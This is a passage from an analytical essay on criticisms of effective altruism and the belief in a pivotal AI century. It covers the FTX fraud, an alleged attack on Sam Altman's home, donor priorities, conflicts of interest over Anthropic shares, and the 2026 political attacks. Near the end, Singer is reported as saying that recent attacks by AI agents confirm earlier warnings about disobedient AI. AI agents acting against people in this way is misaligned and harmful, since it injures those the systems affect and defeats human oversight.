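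The court didn't have to decide which philosophy had motivated him. Belief in a pivotal century could have made him value money more, especially money he could spend soon, and his foundation funded work on AI and pandemics. But the belief doesn't imply that one should repeatedly bet everything or that rules against theft don't apply, and someone who cared only about malaria could have reasoned the same way he did.

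Bankman-Fried also had ordinary motives. Torres mentions a $35 million penthouse and $300 million of property in the Bahamas. Shortly after FTX failed, he told a journalist that his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, so it is hard to know how sincerely he held these views. His moral theory probably helped him excuse the fraud. It was also easier to carry out because FTX lacked an independent board and proper accounts.

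People who had relied on his money suffered too. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. In November its staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some people had left jobs or started projects because of these promises, and lost the income they were counting on. Others had received their money but had to worry that FTX's creditors would reclaim it. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return the roughly $27 million it had received from FTX in 2022.

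### Violence

A belief that AI will kill everyone might also tempt somebody to attack the people building it. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas over a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. They said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing AI company executives.

News organisations have also linked a small group called the Zizians to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Some of its members had spent time with people who worried about AI. But the public evidence about the killings concerns a quarrel with a landlord, the deaths of one member's parents and a shoot-out with border agents. It doesn't show that fear of AI was the motive, so the group shouldn't count as a second example.

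One attack can't show how much the belief increases the risk of violence, but it does show that the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a ban, by force if necessary, which is very different from individuals attacking whomever they blame. An attack on one executive would leave the chips and the knowledge in place, and it would discredit peaceful campaigners. These practical reasons may not persuade a desperate person. A firm moral objection to murder is safer because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

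### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) presented the signatories with a dilemma. If they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger was far off, inequality, abuses by governments and companies, and people misusing AI were more urgent.

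They also doubted that a society that ignored present harms would deal well with future ones. This is still a good point. But their claim about urgency depended on runaway AI requiring a scientific advance nobody could anticipate, and forecast dates have since moved much closer. Narayanan now argues instead that AI is a normal technology.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects on more philosophical grounds. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that multiplying even a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people makes any present concern, including human rights, look trivial. Future lives are much easier to count than dignity or justice, so the calculation leaves out values that are hard to measure while appearing neutral. The probabilities also look more precise than they are, since they come from experts' opinions rather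 than observed frequencies.

Loi and colleagues suspect this approach neglects dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate against a threat to humanity. They admit this claim needs empirical research. Forethought's work on AI-assisted coups is a counterexample, because it treats the loss of democracy as one of the main dangers of the century.

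The best evidence on public attitudes contradicts the idea that fear of an AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them more in every case. But the experiments measured how people felt after reading headlines, and legislators with limited time and donors with fixed budgets still have to choose which risks to address.

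Donors' choices give the charge more support. Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million of grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, counters in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years.

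Both could be right, because Davis's figures cover one funder in one year, while Robinson's claim is about the whole movement. If nearly all of the $490 million went to AI, Robinson's claim would hold for 2025 only if the movement's other donors gave at least $340 million more to global health than to AI. That is possible, since many of them give through GiveWell. But money that Coefficient Giving spends on AI can't go to bed nets, and believers have to defend that choice without relying on the fact that other people still buy nets.

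### Whose interests does the belief serve?

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that people at AI companies who warn of extinction are telling investors that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) makes a similar point about hope. If superintelligence will solve all of humanity's problems, building it quickly becomes a moral duty and an excellent investment. She notes that SpaceX, which is worth more than $2 trillion, relied heavily on this prospect when it sold shares to the public.

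The rich may find the belief flattering as well as profitable. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Davis thinks much of the movement's money now pays for conferences, fellowships and think tanks for its own members. He also thinks AI safety fails the movement's usual tests for a good cause, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe and the field isn't neglected, since it includes a company worth $1.5 trillion.

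The second of these arguments is weak. Investors value Anthropic for the products it can sell, so its share price doesn't measure how much anyone spends on preventing disaster. Davis makes a stronger argument when he says that safety research often makes AI more capable, as the dispute over RLHF illustrates.

Loi and colleagues explain why a company may be comfortable worrying about extinction. The company keeps its profits if AI stays under control and has no use for them if AI kills everyone, whereas a rule about discrimination or water use would cost it money next year. This argument doesn't apply to believers who want a halt, since a halt would ruin some companies. It applies better to those who say that the technology is terribly dangerous and that a particular company should therefore build it first.

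Williams distrusts the movement's ties to AI companies and also thinks it is too willing to hand the future to AI. The second concern is partly about values, because someone who would welcome digital people replacing humans may accept risks that most people would refuse, even if they own no shares in an AI company.

The clearest evidence for this charge is financial. Anthropic's founders, its staff and its Public Benefit Fund have set aside or pledged shares worth roughly $250 billion on paper. If a halt to AI development halved the share price, charities could lose about $125 billion. Much of the money will go to causes outside effective altruism, but the prospect of the rest could still influence people. A charity might avoid campaigning for a halt, or a grant-maker might leave such campaigns off a list it sends to donors in the industry. Effective altruists raised these possibilities on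 the movement's forum before Anthropic went public, and some thought their colleagues worried far more about when to spend the money than about how it might affect their judgement.

They suggested that charities publish what share of their income comes from people with large stakes in AI, and that individuals disclose their own investments. Disclosure lets outsiders discount what an organisation says about AI companies, but it doesn't make an organisation that depends on the money any freer to say something different. METR's policy of refusing donations from AI companies and their executives does more, though few charities could afford it if most of their donors came to work in AI.

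### Is the case too vague to criticise?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that Karnofsky never gave a test for deciding which of two centuries is more important. Without one, readers can agree that this "could be" the most important century while meaning different things, and a sceptic has no definite claim to refute. The critic also objects to how often Karnofsky calls his view "wild" or "wacky". This may disarm readers who would otherwise dismiss it, and make agreeing feel like joining an exciting group that knows something others don't.

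A long argument can also give its supporters too much confidence. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and 90% of the people who reach each step accept it. Only 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, will accept the conclusion. But each sceptic will have rejected a step that 90% of the people who considered it accept. Believers can therefore find every objection unpopular even though most people reject the argument. Trammell, who made this point, concluded that widespread doubt is some evidence against such an argument even when no single objection looks convincing.

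The charge is fair to the slogan but less fair to the whole series. Karnofsky published probabilities for several steps, discussed the low prior odds that any given century is the most important, and wrote a separate essay about what he meant by the phrase. A commenter also pointed out that he had called his general attitude rigorous but never promised that much rigour in his blog posts. MacAskill had already given a precise definition by 2020, and philosophers have criticised it since, so loose writing didn't prevent scrutiny. But far more people may have changed careers after reading the slogan than have read the philosophers.

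Exaggeration is a more serious problem than vagueness. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026), a member of the movement, discusses the wing of AI safety that says the chance of extinction is above 50%. She writes that some of these people believe it, but after many conversations she thinks more of them expect a smaller chance and express certainty to make others act. This is her impression, not a survey result, but if she is right, some believers are already letting the stakes excuse a kind of dishonesty.

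### Do the limits hold under pressure?

Believers can answer the charge of recklessness by pointing out that leading effective altruists have long told members not to lie, steal or coerce people for a good cause. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky warned that trying to maximise a single good is dangerous, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation. On AI, he advised against rushing.

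Even someone who cares only about consequences has a good reason to follow such rules. Suppose fraud is tempting in 100,000 situations and would do more good than harm in 100 of them. A careful person correctly approves 90 of those 100 frauds, but also mistakenly approves 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900. About 98% of the frauds this person approves are mistakes. It is better never to commit fraud unless a justified fraud does about 56 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

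Effort may do more good in a pivotal century, but mistakes may also do more damage. FTX's collapse took money and trust from people working on AI safety in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Believers who consider only the good might think that if effort now counts for 100 times as much as usual, breaking a rule is justified. Even if they consider both, a rule that rests on weighing the good against the damage is weakest when somebody feels surest that the stakes are exceptional.

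Moral uncertainty may also limit recklessness. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that only total welfare matters and 20% likely that stealing is wrong whatever it achieves. They might refuse to steal because the second view could be right. But if they average the two views, weighted by probability, 10 million expected lives will probably outweigh the wrong of one theft. Moral uncertainty restrains them only if they rule out certain acts because of the second view, or cap the extra influence a view gets when it implies enormous stakes.

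Limits that other people can enforce are therefore more reliable. An independent board might have asked where FTX's money was going, and an auditor could have found that money was missing without accepting or refuting Bankman-Fried's philosophy. Anthropic's old promise to stop training in certain circumstances had no such protection, because the company could rewrite it when competition made it hard to keep. That change was legal and public and is not comparable to fraud, but it shows how pressure can weaken a promise that a company can revise alone.

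Tens of thousands of people have taken part in effective altruism, and very few have committed serious crimes in its name. One huge fraud and one alleged attack can't establish that believers are more dangerous than other people, but they suggest the movement should worry less about the average member than about the rare person who takes the arithmetic literally and has either great power or nothing to lose.

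### The political attacks of 2026

After Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and that his adviser David Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

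A memo by a Trump political adviser then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and names Amodei as one of the people who built its network. It also lists views on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds that would alarm conservatives, without showing that Amodei holds any of them. Amodei says he is not a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with its label.

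Most of this is guilt by association and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but two parts deserve an answer. The memo mentions the family tie between Anthropic's leaders and Karnofsky, which is a real conflict of interest regardless of who raises it. The administration also argues that slowing down would let China win the AI race. This is a version of the competition frame, which many believers in a pivotal century accept. But Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes another motive: fear that a slowdown would cause a fall in a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. She sees the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to laws.

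The attacks don't seem to have calmed that anxiety. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Not all the critics are on the right. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

The movement has responded by trying to explain itself. Robinson told eNCA that its ideas are strange enough that people can honestly misunderstand them, and that it could better describe how it handles hard trade-offs. He considers the attention an opportunity and says the movement is growing again after several difficult years. It has no official leader or spokesperson, so attacks are harder to answer, but no one person's views represent everyone's.

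Singer (2026) also defends effective altruism. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, he rejects the "bad faith attacks" and says that GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He adds that effective altruists warned about disobedient AI a decade ago and that recent attacks by AI agents have proved them right, though he says he is not an "AI doomer". The lives saved are good evidence against the claim that the movement cares more about shrimp than people, but they don't address the worry he raised in 2021 about what a future believer with much more power might do with the same ideas.
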